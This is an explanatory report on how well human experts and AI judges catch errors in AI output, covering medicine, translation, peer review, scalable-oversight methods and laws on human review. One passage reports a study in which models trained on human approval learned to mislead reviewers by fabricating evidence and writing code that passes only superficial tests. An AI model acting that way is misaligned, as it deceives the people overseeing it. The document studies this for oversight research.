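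Some apparent misses are differences of opinion. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately about what kind of false statement an AI had made and how much clinical risk it posed. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is unsafe or just incomplete, much as the professional translators disagreed about severe errors.

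Disagreement makes it harder to measure how well anyone reviews. Suppose a hospital uses one physician's list of 50 errors as the standard, but most colleagues would accept ten of them as correct. A reviewer who finds the 40 real errors and rightly leaves the other ten alone will be scored as detecting only 80%. But disagreement can't explain most of Biro and colleagues' results. At least 13 of the 20 physicians left the misspelled medicine name uncorrected, and no one would consider that spelling correct.

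Agreement between reviewers can be misleading too. Schroeder and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI suggestions made people who label texts agree with one another more. If two doctors approve the same AI draft, they may have reached the same conclusion independently, or both may have been swayed by the draft. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if one of them had diagnosed the case before reading the draft.

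### Loss of skill

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that experts need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

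The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. It also compared fairly short periods before and after the change, so it can't show whether the loss lasts.

*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* is more optimistic, noting that endoscopists find more adenomas with AI. This is compatible with the Polish result, because doctors may find more while the AI is running and fewer when it is off. The article also cites a review in which people and AI together outperformed either alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two.

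A doctor whose unaided skill has declined would probably be worse at noticing an adenoma that the AI missed. The Polish study did not test this, since it measured how well doctors worked without AI.

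## Whether AI assistance can replace the reviewer's expertise

Experts are slow and expensive, and they do not always check carefully, as the physicians who sent faulty AI-drafted replies show. People may therefore want another AI to do some of the checking. It could replace the expert, help the expert, or help someone without expertise do the expert's job.

### LLM judges in place of specialists

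*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski et al., 2024) compared LLM judges with dietitians and mental health specialists in choosing the better of two answers. The specialists agreed with the judge 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement varied with the question, partly because personal advice about diet has to be specific enough to act on, while mental health advice can be broader.

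An LLM judge told to act as a specialist also agreed less with lay users, who may look for different things in an answer. A single LLM judge may therefore be unable to stand in for both experts and lay users.

Later models did about as well in other fields. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models 1,000 texts from finance, law and biomedicine, with the guidelines human experts had used to label them. Four models matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average, but all four scored at least 83% on one legal task and no more than 47% on another. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered their average accuracy.

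*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) summarises a review of 20 language tasks by Bavaresco and others, which found that models' judgements were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. On that evidence, a low-cost LLM judge is more like a generalist than a specialist.

An LLM judge can still be the better choice because it costs much less. Suppose it costs $0.10 per item and catches 50% of errors, while the $15 expert from the earlier example catches 70%. If 5% of items are faulty, the expert catches one more error per 100 items and costs $1,490 more. Assuming both raise the same number of false alarms and correctly fix the errors they catch, the expert is worth paying for only if an average error costs more than $1,490.

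### Judging translations in 70 language pairs

Almaghout and colleagues at Apple had four models mark translation errors and compared the models' marks with those of human annotators. Their largest test covered long web texts in 70 language pairs, each with two independent rounds of human MQM marks. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and nearly all the scores fell below that, for people as well as models.

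For translations out of English, two of the models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. For translations between two languages other than English, three of the four models agreed with the annotators better than the annotators did with each other. But the annotators agreed so little on these translations that a model could do this without being good at the task.

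The models did worse on data from the 2025 WMT competition, where annotators gave each translation an overall score. The best of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat human agreement in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, fell short in 20 and showed no clear difference in the other 16.

The models did worst on minor errors. In data from the 2023 WMT competition, human annotators' marks for minor errors overlapped with each other by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the models' marks overlapped with the annotators' by 0.12 to 0.17. The gap was smaller for major errors, where the overlap was 0.45 among annotators and 0.31 to 0.43 between models and annotators. An organisation that only wants to stop serious errors therefore loses less by using a model than one that wants polished text.

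About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing and news. The instructions said to give a translation in the wrong variety a zero. The human annotators did so consistently, but the models grading them gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate. An Egyptian reader with no training in translation would have noticed the problem in the first sentence.

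None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, and the researchers switched off or limited reasoning in the three open ones. Stronger models may well do better, but the models' failure to follow a plain instruction about Arabic suggests that a buyer should test for the same failure before relying on a stronger model.

### AI peer reviews

The strongest evidence that AI can replace expert reviewers comes from peer review of research papers. People write most of these papers, so reviewing them is not quite the same as reviewing AI output, but it takes similar expertise.

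*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with those from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts. Authors and former journal editors rated the rapidPeer reviews very highly. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each of 124 papers, one from the same instructions as the human reviewers and one with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews and chose the AI review in all 134 pairs.

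AI judges may favour AI writing, so three former editors of leading journals also compared ten randomly chosen pairs of AI and human reviews, without knowing that an AI was involved. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). Treating the judgements as independent gives a plausible range of 69% to 96% for the true share, but the real uncertainty is larger because the same three people judged the same ten pairs. Still, this result would be surprising if editors generally preferred the human reviews.

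The political scientist Musgrave calls the paper interesting but overclaimed. He argues the sample is too small and particular to show that AI "dominates" peer review. He also objects that the judges did not see the papers, so they may have compared the reviews' writing rather than their accuracy, and that the study had no placebo test to separate form from substance.

Musgrave's last point is wrong, or at least too strong. The AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in an AI's style, and also among reviews of similar length. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later check in which the AI judge received the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The editors didn't take part in that check, so Musgrave's objection about the missing papers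 still applies to their judgments. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

Musgrave's other objection is harder to answer with more data. The judges scored the reviews against a list of topics, such as methods and framing, which favours a reviewer who covers everything. He thinks a good human reviewer instead finds the few points that matter most. King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review led to better papers.

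In a larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 specialist scientists read 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of them. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

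The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Most of their mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers with many files, or exaggerating trivial faults. The format may have helped them, because the researchers told them to make at most five points and support each with quotations, while human reviewers had no such rules and made about nine points on average. A human might also have scored higher under the same rules.

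Other comparisons are less favourable. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than another individual human reviewer did, but mostly because the AI reviews were longer. Many of the AI's extra points did not appear in the human reviews, so someone would have to check them.

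A current model can probably write a more useful set of comments overall than many experts would, but that does not make it a reliable last check. For example, a reviewer who approves discharge instructions has to catch a wrong dose, and good comments on other faults do not make up for missing it.

### Judging AI safety proposals

Some expert judgements have no answer that anyone can look up. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and almost every other model was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The estimate for human researchers was 77%.

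With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test shows a gap between models and people more reliably than it ranks the models. The human figure is also an estimate. A stricter calculation gave 83%, but it covered only 50 of the pairs.

Baig and colleagues had difficulty establishing an expert standard. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals. At first, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements they were strongly confident in, and rose further when the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The experts' 77% therefore applies to questions where one expert was sure of the answer. On a random pair of proposals, the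 experts would hardly have done better than the models.

Many of Fable 5's errors came from the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, where the proposals answered different questions. This implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 right. On those 18 pairs, the models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the rubric told both researchers and models not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points, so part of the gap may be easy to close.

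### AI that helps an expert

MQM re-annotation, which Riley and colleagues tested, is a simple way for an AI to help an expert reviewer. The method takes two steps:

1. A first reviewer, either a person or an AI system, marks the errors in a translation.
2. A professional translator opens the same text with those marks already in place, and can delete them, change them or add new ones.

Translators changed much more when they rechecked an AI's error marks than when they rechecked marks made by humans. They kept fewer than half of the AI's marks unchanged and deleted a quarter or slightly more. For every 100 marks the AI had made, they added about 174 in Chinese-English and 202 in English-German. The AI had missed most of the errors the translators found, and translators working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did.

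Even so, the AI's marks helped. Riley and colleagues compared translators' marks with a standard set that people had checked twice. Translators who started from an AI's marks generally came closer to this standard than those who started without any, and they took 12% less time in Chinese-English and 2% less in English-German.

Translators who used the AI made about as many marks as translators usually make unaided, so the benefit probably didn't come from marking more. The AI may have pointed them to some errors they would have missed, while they overlooked others they would have found alone. Some translators were also too ready to keep false errors the researchers had planted, an example of automation bias. The AI systems were built on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and newer systems should leave translators less to add.

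Almaghout and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Zouhar and others in which annotators who started from an AI's suggestions marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without them. Filling in the results for segments where the AI found no errors also cut costs by 24%. This is risky because people can't find errors the AI missed in segments they skip.

An AI can also comment on the expert's review. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* discusses a randomised experiment on roughly 20,000 peer reviews. The tool used in the experiment, Review Feedback Agent, relied on five language models to look for ways to improve a review, according to PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser*. Of the reviewers who received its feedback, 27% revised their reviews, which were typically 80 words longer than those in the control group. Other experts, who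 did not know which reviewers had received help, found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

This arrangement carries less risk of anchoring than giving the reviewer an AI draft, because the expert forms a view first, as the clinicians did before seeing the AI's diagnosis of an ear. But the experiment measured how informative the reviews were, not whether they caught more errors, and nearly three-quarters of the reviewers changed nothing.

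### Sandwiching: non-experts with AI help

AI assistance would save the most if it helped a generalist do an expert's review. AI safety researchers study this because they expect AI systems to produce work that no person can easily judge. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

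In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability on a task falls between a non-expert's and an expert's. The non-expert does the task using the model, without the expert's help, and researchers then score the result against the expert's answers.

In a hypothetical example, a bilingual person without medical training reviews translated discharge instructions. Alone, this person catches 30% of the errors that clinicians have found. The AI alone catches 50%, and the two together catch 60%. AI assistance doubles the person's detection rate, but the person adds only 10 percentage points to the AI's. Reporting only the doubling in a sandwiching experiment would make the arrangement look better than it is.

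*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an encouraging early test. People could chat with an unreliable model while they answered hard exam questions and questions about a long text they had little time to read. They did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model did alone.

Researchers then tried to make the model's mistakes easier to spot. In debate, two advisers argue for different answers and a judge without the relevant knowledge decides who is right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024),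 Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help.

These judges could have understood the text but had not seen it, so a debater could help them by quoting the decisive sentence. A quotation from a pharmacology paper may not help someone who can't tell whether it applies to the patient. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), which used weaker models as judges, reports results consistent with this concern. Debate worked better than having the judge answer alone when the judge had not seen the text, but the results were mixed on tasks where nothing was hidden.

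A simpler form of assistance is critique, in which a model lists possible flaws in an output and a person decides whether they are real. *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people who saw such critiques identified about 50% more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that, for code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred a model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, while catching about as many bugs. Because these people could program, the experiment is better evidence about helping experts than about replacing their expertise.

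The newest trials with laypeople (the UK chatbot trial and the skin study described earlier) are less promising. They show that simply giving a non-expert an AI does not make the person a good judge of its advice. Both used a single AI adviser with nobody to argue against it, so they don't show that debate would fail.

Training can also make an AI's mistakes harder to see. Developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues compared models before and after such training, giving people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The models had not become better at the tasks, but people approved their wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming tasks.

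An answer earned approval if it looked right to a hurried reviewer. So, without being told to deceive anyone, the models learned to select or make up supporting evidence, and to write code that passed the simple tests people tried but failed on other inputs. An AI assistant trained on the approval of non-experts may therefore be most convincing to the people least able to check it.

### Shared mistakes and the need for a right answer

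A model that checks a similar model may share its mistakes. Translation systems tend to slip into Modern Standard Arabic when translating into Egyptian Arabic, because much more text exists in the standard form. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that the models judging the Egyptian Arabic translations favoured the standard form for the same reason, and so approved the error the systems were prone to make.

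AI reviewers also repeat one another more than human reviewers do. In Kim and colleagues' study, 21% of the criticisms overlapped when two AIs reviewed the same paper, compared with 3% for two humans. No human had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, so adding an AI to a human panel contributed new ones. A second AI added less, much as a second radiologist adds less when both tend to miss the same things.

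Letting the models discuss their answers does not remove the problem. Tseng and colleagues had three models label a text, read one another's reasons and label it again. After two rounds, the models agreed almost perfectly and were more accurate than before. But the team assumed that discussion could not produce a right answer unless at least one model had started with it, and even then the models did not always settle on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Someone who saw only the final agreement could have mistaken it for near-certainty.

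To measure an AI reviewer's accuracy, someone has to establish the right answers without relying on it. Sandwiching needs an expert's answers for this, and Baig and colleagues needed ten researchers and many hours of discussion to settle 92 comparisons. AI help can greatly reduce how many outputs an expert has to read, but an organisation with no expert to check even a sample can't tell whether its AI reviewer is catching the errors or making the same ones.

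<!-- Editor: none of the researcher's pages covers sandwiching, debate, critique or Wen et al., and the 68% and 64% from Szymanski et al. are not in the excerpt supplied. Those passages are written from memory and need checking against the papers. -->

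## Laws and standards that say who must review

For some organisations, a law or professional standard specifies who must check the AI's output, so they can't choose a reviewer just by weighing costs against detection rates. These rules regulate the reviewer's qualifications much more closely than the quality of the review.

### The US rule on machine-translated health information

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive US federal money, which covers almost every hospital. Regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2024 apply this ban to language. One clause, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), deals with machine translation. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the online text of the regulation, a "qualified human translator" must review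 a machine translation in any of three situations:

1. The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care. A consent form would qualify, as would a letter refusing insurance cover.
2. Accuracy is essential, as it is for the dose of a medicine.
3. The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. This could include a laboratory report, or a leaflet that tells patients to "keep an eye on" a wound.

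Any one of these conditions is enough to require review, so most clinical text needs it, though a sign giving the cafeteria's opening hours probably doesn't. Even a short, plain sentence can need a careful check. During the consultation on the rule, a commenter pointed out that a state health department's website had translated "the vaccine is not required" into Spanish as "the vaccine is not necessary" (Federal Register, 2024).

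Some respondents to the consultation wanted a human to check every machine translation, while others wanted an exception for emergencies. HHS allowed some flexibility, so an ambulance crew with no other way to talk to a patient may use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. That check comes too late to prevent a misunderstanding in the ambulance, but the hospital may still be able to correct it. Where the rule doesn't require review, HHS recommends warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

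### Who counts as a qualified translator

A qualified translator must meet three conditions, set out in eCFR's *Definitions*. The person must:

- have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both English and the other language;
- be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the text needs, without additions or omissions and while preserving its tone;
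- follow generally accepted ethical principles for translators, including confidentiality.

Growing up speaking Spanish does not by itself qualify a nurse to review translated discharge instructions. HHS warned healthcare organisations in a letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), that people's own account of their proficiency is not enough. The regulation's category of "qualified bilingual/multilingual staff" covers only spoken help, so a nurse in that category would also have to show that they can read and write both languages and translate between them before reviewing the instructions.

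The bilinguals who came close to professional translators in the English-Russian studies had certified English skills, so their results don't show that self-declared bilinguals would do as well. But the regulation doesn't require a degree, certificate or particular exam, and it lets hospitals decide how translators demonstrate their ability. It also describes the ability to translate well, which is not quite the same as the ability to find errors in a fluent draft.

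The definition covers some cultural knowledge because it mentions tone. A translator who let a hospital use the informal *Nimm* ("take") with a 70-year-old German patient would arguably fail to preserve the tone of the English. HHS also agreed that cultural competency is a key factor in accuracy, because a Spanish word can mean one thing to a person from Puerto Rico and another to a person from Mexico. However, it declined to require translators to come from the communities they serve.

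The definition doesn't require clinical knowledge beyond the vocabulary. A translator who faithfully reproduces a doctor's wrong dose has done what the rule asks.

### Whether the US rule still applies

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity. The other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026), and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination.

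In July 2026, HHS weakened its enforcement of a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which also bans discrimination by national origin. HHS now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination. Hospitals that hand out bad translations rarely intend to discriminate, so complaints under Title VI will be harder to win. The change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, and the translation clause sets its own specific requirement. A hospital might still argue that the same limit should apply to Section 1557, because Section 1557 borrows from Title VI.

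After President Trump ordered that English be the country's official language, the Justice Department encouraged agencies to consider English-only services and to use machine translation to save money, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argues in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that neither the order nor the department's guidance changes what hospitals must do, because both address federal agencies and neither can override a regulation.

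Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that HHS's Office for Civil Rights judges complaints case by case and gives particular weight to how important the communication was. The rule sets no maximum number of errors. Patients can also sue in some circumstances. Hospitals don't always follow the rule. Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* summarises a report by the US Commission on Civil Rights that lists untrained bilingual staff and machine translation without clear quality controls among the current problems.

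### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between providers, who develop them, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

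Under Article 14, the system must let the overseer understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Being aware of it may not be enough, since physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The system's logs must record who confirmed the match.

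These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Such systems are either stand-alone systems used in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices. A general translation tool is in neither group. Even in a listed field such as asylum, the Act's introductory text gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can be exempt from the high-risk rules. A Paris hospital that machine-translates its discharge instructions therefore probably has no duty under Article 26(2) to have anyone check them, although other laws may require it.

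None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

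The Act doesn't define "necessary competence". Its introductory text mentions "an adequate level of AI literacy", which means knowledge of AI rather than of the subject under review. A bank could train a clerk thoroughly in how its credit-scoring system works without teaching the clerk to judge whether a self-employed plumber can afford a loan. The 2026 amendments also relaxed the Act's general duty on AI literacy, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

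In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities advised that EU data protection law requires human involvement in an automated decision to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who sees only a credit score would fall short of that advice.

### Standards for translators and duties for lawyers

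Translation companies can follow ISO 18587, an international standard from 2017 for post-editing, which is voluntary unless a contract requires it. It lists six competences for post-editors: translation, command of both languages, research, culture, technology and the subject of the text. It therefore asks for cultural and domain knowledge more explicitly than either law does. To qualify, a post-editor needs one of the following:

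- a degree in translation or a related field;
- a degree in another subject and two years of full-time professional experience;
- five years of full-time professional experience.

The standard also tells post-editors to make sure that the translation has not added or left out information, which means comparing it with the source.

ASTM F2575, an American translation standard updated in 2023, recommends labelling a text either "bilingually reviewed translation" (BRT) or "unedited machine translation" (UMT), according to MasterWord's *Checklist*, a guide from a company that sells language services. A nurse who sees "UMT" on a consent form knows that nobody has reviewed it. "BRT" is less informative, because the label is the same whether the reviewer spent 30 seconds or 15 minutes on a page.

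Lawyers have a professional duty to check their own work. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association said that lawyers who use generative AI must understand its limits and verify its output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. The opinion is advisory, but courts can punish lawyers who file false citations. In *Noland*, the case with 21 fabricated quotations, the California court wrote that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing.

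Under the bar opinion, a lawyer who has compared an AI's summaries with a sample of the original contracts and found them accurate need not check every later summary by hand. This test measures the AI's error rate but doesn't measure how many errors the lawyer would catch.

| Rule | What triggers review | Required competence | Proof of review | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557 rule | Machine translation of health text that is critical, must be accurate, or is complex, non-literal or technical | Proven ability in both languages, specialised vocabulary, ethics | No particular form | None |
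| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Use of a high-risk AI system (from December 2027 or August 2028) | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | System logs, which must name the reviewers only for remote biometric identification | None |
| ISO 18587 | A company or contract adopts the standard | Six competences, plus a degree or experience | Documented process for ensuring that post-editors qualify | None |
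| ASTM F2575 labels | A translation provider adopts the standard | The label itself gives no details of the reviewer's qualifications | BRT or UMT label | None |
| US lawyers' duties | A lawyer uses AI for legal work | A lawyer who understands the tool's limits | The lawyer's signature on court filings | None |

The AI Act requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but it doesn't require anyone to state how well human overseers catch the system's errors. A buyer could therefore know that a system is wrong in 5% of cases without knowing whether the person checking it will catch most of those errors or almost none.

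### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some let officials override the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all wrongly assume people can provide the oversight expected of them, when the evidence suggests that people mostly can't.

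If he is right, a review requirement gives false reassurance. An agency can answer critics of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and so keep using a system it might otherwise have had to abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the official who approved the output, even if that official could not realistically have spotted the error.

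Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

One argument for a duty to review is that it makes somebody accountable. A hospital that gives a family an unchecked Somali translation has broken a specific rule, and the family's lawyer doesn't have to prove how the software went wrong. Without the rule, a hospital under pressure to save money could send out machine translations that nobody had read. Even an imperfect check may be much better than none, as it was for post-edited translations in several languages.

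How well someone can review AI output depends largely on what they can compare it with. Green drew heavily on research into algorithms that predict events, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official can't look up the right answer, and may never learn it if the defendant stays in jail, whereas a translator can check the output against the English text. Green's argument is therefore stronger against relying on human oversight of high-risk predictions under the AI Act than against the US translation rule. But the physicians who missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts had each patient's message in front of them, so having the evidence doesn't guarantee a good review.

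Testing could answer part of Green's objection. Suppose two hospitals each produce 200 machine translations that each contain a dangerous error, and qualified translators review them all. The translators catch 90% of the errors at one hospital and 30% at the other, so 20 dangerous translations reach families from the first and 140 from the second. An inspector who checked only the translators' qualifications would find nothing wrong at either hospital. If the rule also required hospitals to measure their detection rates, the second would have to explain its low rate.

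Green's proposal also calls for evidence, so he and defenders of review rules disagree mainly about what should happen until that evidence exists. He would not let an agency use the algorithm in the meantime. Waiting can also harm patients if their hospital has no other way to get them a translation that day. A testing requirement would need careful drafting too, because a hospital that wrote its own test could plant errors that anyone would notice.

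<!-- Editor: the researcher's pages do not contain the text of AI Act Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26 or its recitals, the 2018 data protection guidelines, ISO 18587, ABA Formal Opinion 512, the Noland wording or Green's paper. Those passages are written from memory and need checking, the AI Act ones against the consolidated text after Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. No search for newer Commission guidance on "necessary competence" is among the pages. -->

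## How to assign reviewers and test whether they catch errors

A hospital that uses AI should send each output to someone who can spot the likely errors, then plant some errors to check whether that person catches them.

### Matching errors to reviewers

Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft discharge instructions, replies to patients' messages, letters to insurers and appointment letters, all in English. It can assign reviewers in five steps:

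1. List the errors that matter in each content type. Complaints and past corrections are a good start, but experts should add errors that nobody has reported, because a patient may never learn that a warning was missing.
2. Write down what a reviewer needs in order to see each error, including any document to compare the text with.
3. Automate every check that a program can do reliably. This can include an LLM judge, if somebody has tested it against experts' answers.
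4. Give generalists the errors that any careful reader can see, along with the documents they need.
5. Reserve experts for the errors that remain.

The first step is to decide what the text is for. In the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Better reviewer training won't settle this disagreement until somebody in charge decides what the chatbot should help people do.

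For discharge instructions, the list might look like this:

| Possible error | What it takes to see it | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|
| The dose differs from the doctor's order | The order | A program |
| Two sentences contradict each other | Careful reading | A generalist |
| The follow-up appointment is missing | The patient's record and a checklist | A generalist |
| A warning sign for this illness is missing | Clinical training | A clinician |
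| The usual wording frightens or offends patients | Knowing how patients react | A panel of patients, who read a few examples and not every item |

### Why generalists should not choose what experts see

Many organisations would prefer a tiered review, in which a generalist reads everything and passes anything suspicious to an expert. This saves expert time, but the expert can only correct errors that the generalist has noticed.

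Suppose 50 of 1,000 instructions contain a dosing error that the automatic checks missed. As in the earlier hospital example, a reader without medical training notices 10% of such errors and a clinician notices 80%. The first reader sends 5 of the 50 to the clinician, who confirms 4, so 46 errors reach patients. If the clinician read all 1,000 instructions, 10 errors would reach patients. The hospital would not see the problem in its records, because the clinician confirms most of the errors in the items they receive.

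Routing output to reviewers by content type means nobody has to notice an error before an expert checks the output. If an instruction could contain a dosing error that only a clinician would see, it goes to a clinician, even if it looks normal.

When there are too few experts to read everything, they should also check a random sample of the items that would otherwise be released without expert review. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends full reviews of randomly chosen cases. Random checks are useful because an AI can repeat the same error across many cases, whereas human errors tend to vary.

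*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that in some settings no number of extra AI runs can replace such a sample. The runs show how often answers pass the automatic checks, but not whether those answers would satisfy an expert.

However, sampling may not satisfy the law. Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, occasional spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement in automated decisions about people, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass*.

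### Dividing 30 expert hours

Each week the hospital produces 1,000 items and has 30 hours of clinicians' time, enough for 180 reviews at 10 minutes each. The table uses assumed figures for the errors left after the automatic checks and the generalist's review, and leaves out false alarms. The loss avoided per review is the error rate times the share of errors the clinician fixes times the loss from an error.

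| Content type | Items a week | Items with an error | Share the clinician fixes | Loss per error | Loss avoided per review | Loss avoided per expert minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions | 120 | 4% | 70% | $2,000 | $56 | $5.60 |
| Replies to patients | 300 | 5% | 60% | $800 | $24 | $2.40 |
| Letters to insurers | 180 | 10% | 50% | $200 | $10 | $1.00 |
| Appointment letters | 400 | 2% | 80% | $50 | $0.80 | $0.08 |

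The clinicians should start at the top with all 120 discharge instructions, which take 20 hours, and use the remaining 10 hours to read 60 of the 300 replies. They would avoid about $8,160 of loss a week. If they instead read 18% of each content type, they would avoid about $2,890. If they started with the content type where errors are most common, they would spend all 30 hours on letters to insurers and avoid only $1,800.

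The table also shows whether to pay for more hours. If a clinician's review costs $15, as in the earlier example, another hour of reviewing replies costs $90 and avoids $144 of loss. It would be worth paying for 40 more hours to cover the other 240 replies, but not for reviewing the letters to insurers, because each $15 review avoids only $10 of loss.

The order can change if some items take less time to check. If a clinician could check a letter to an insurer in two minutes, the loss avoided would be $5.00 a minute and these letters would move up to second.

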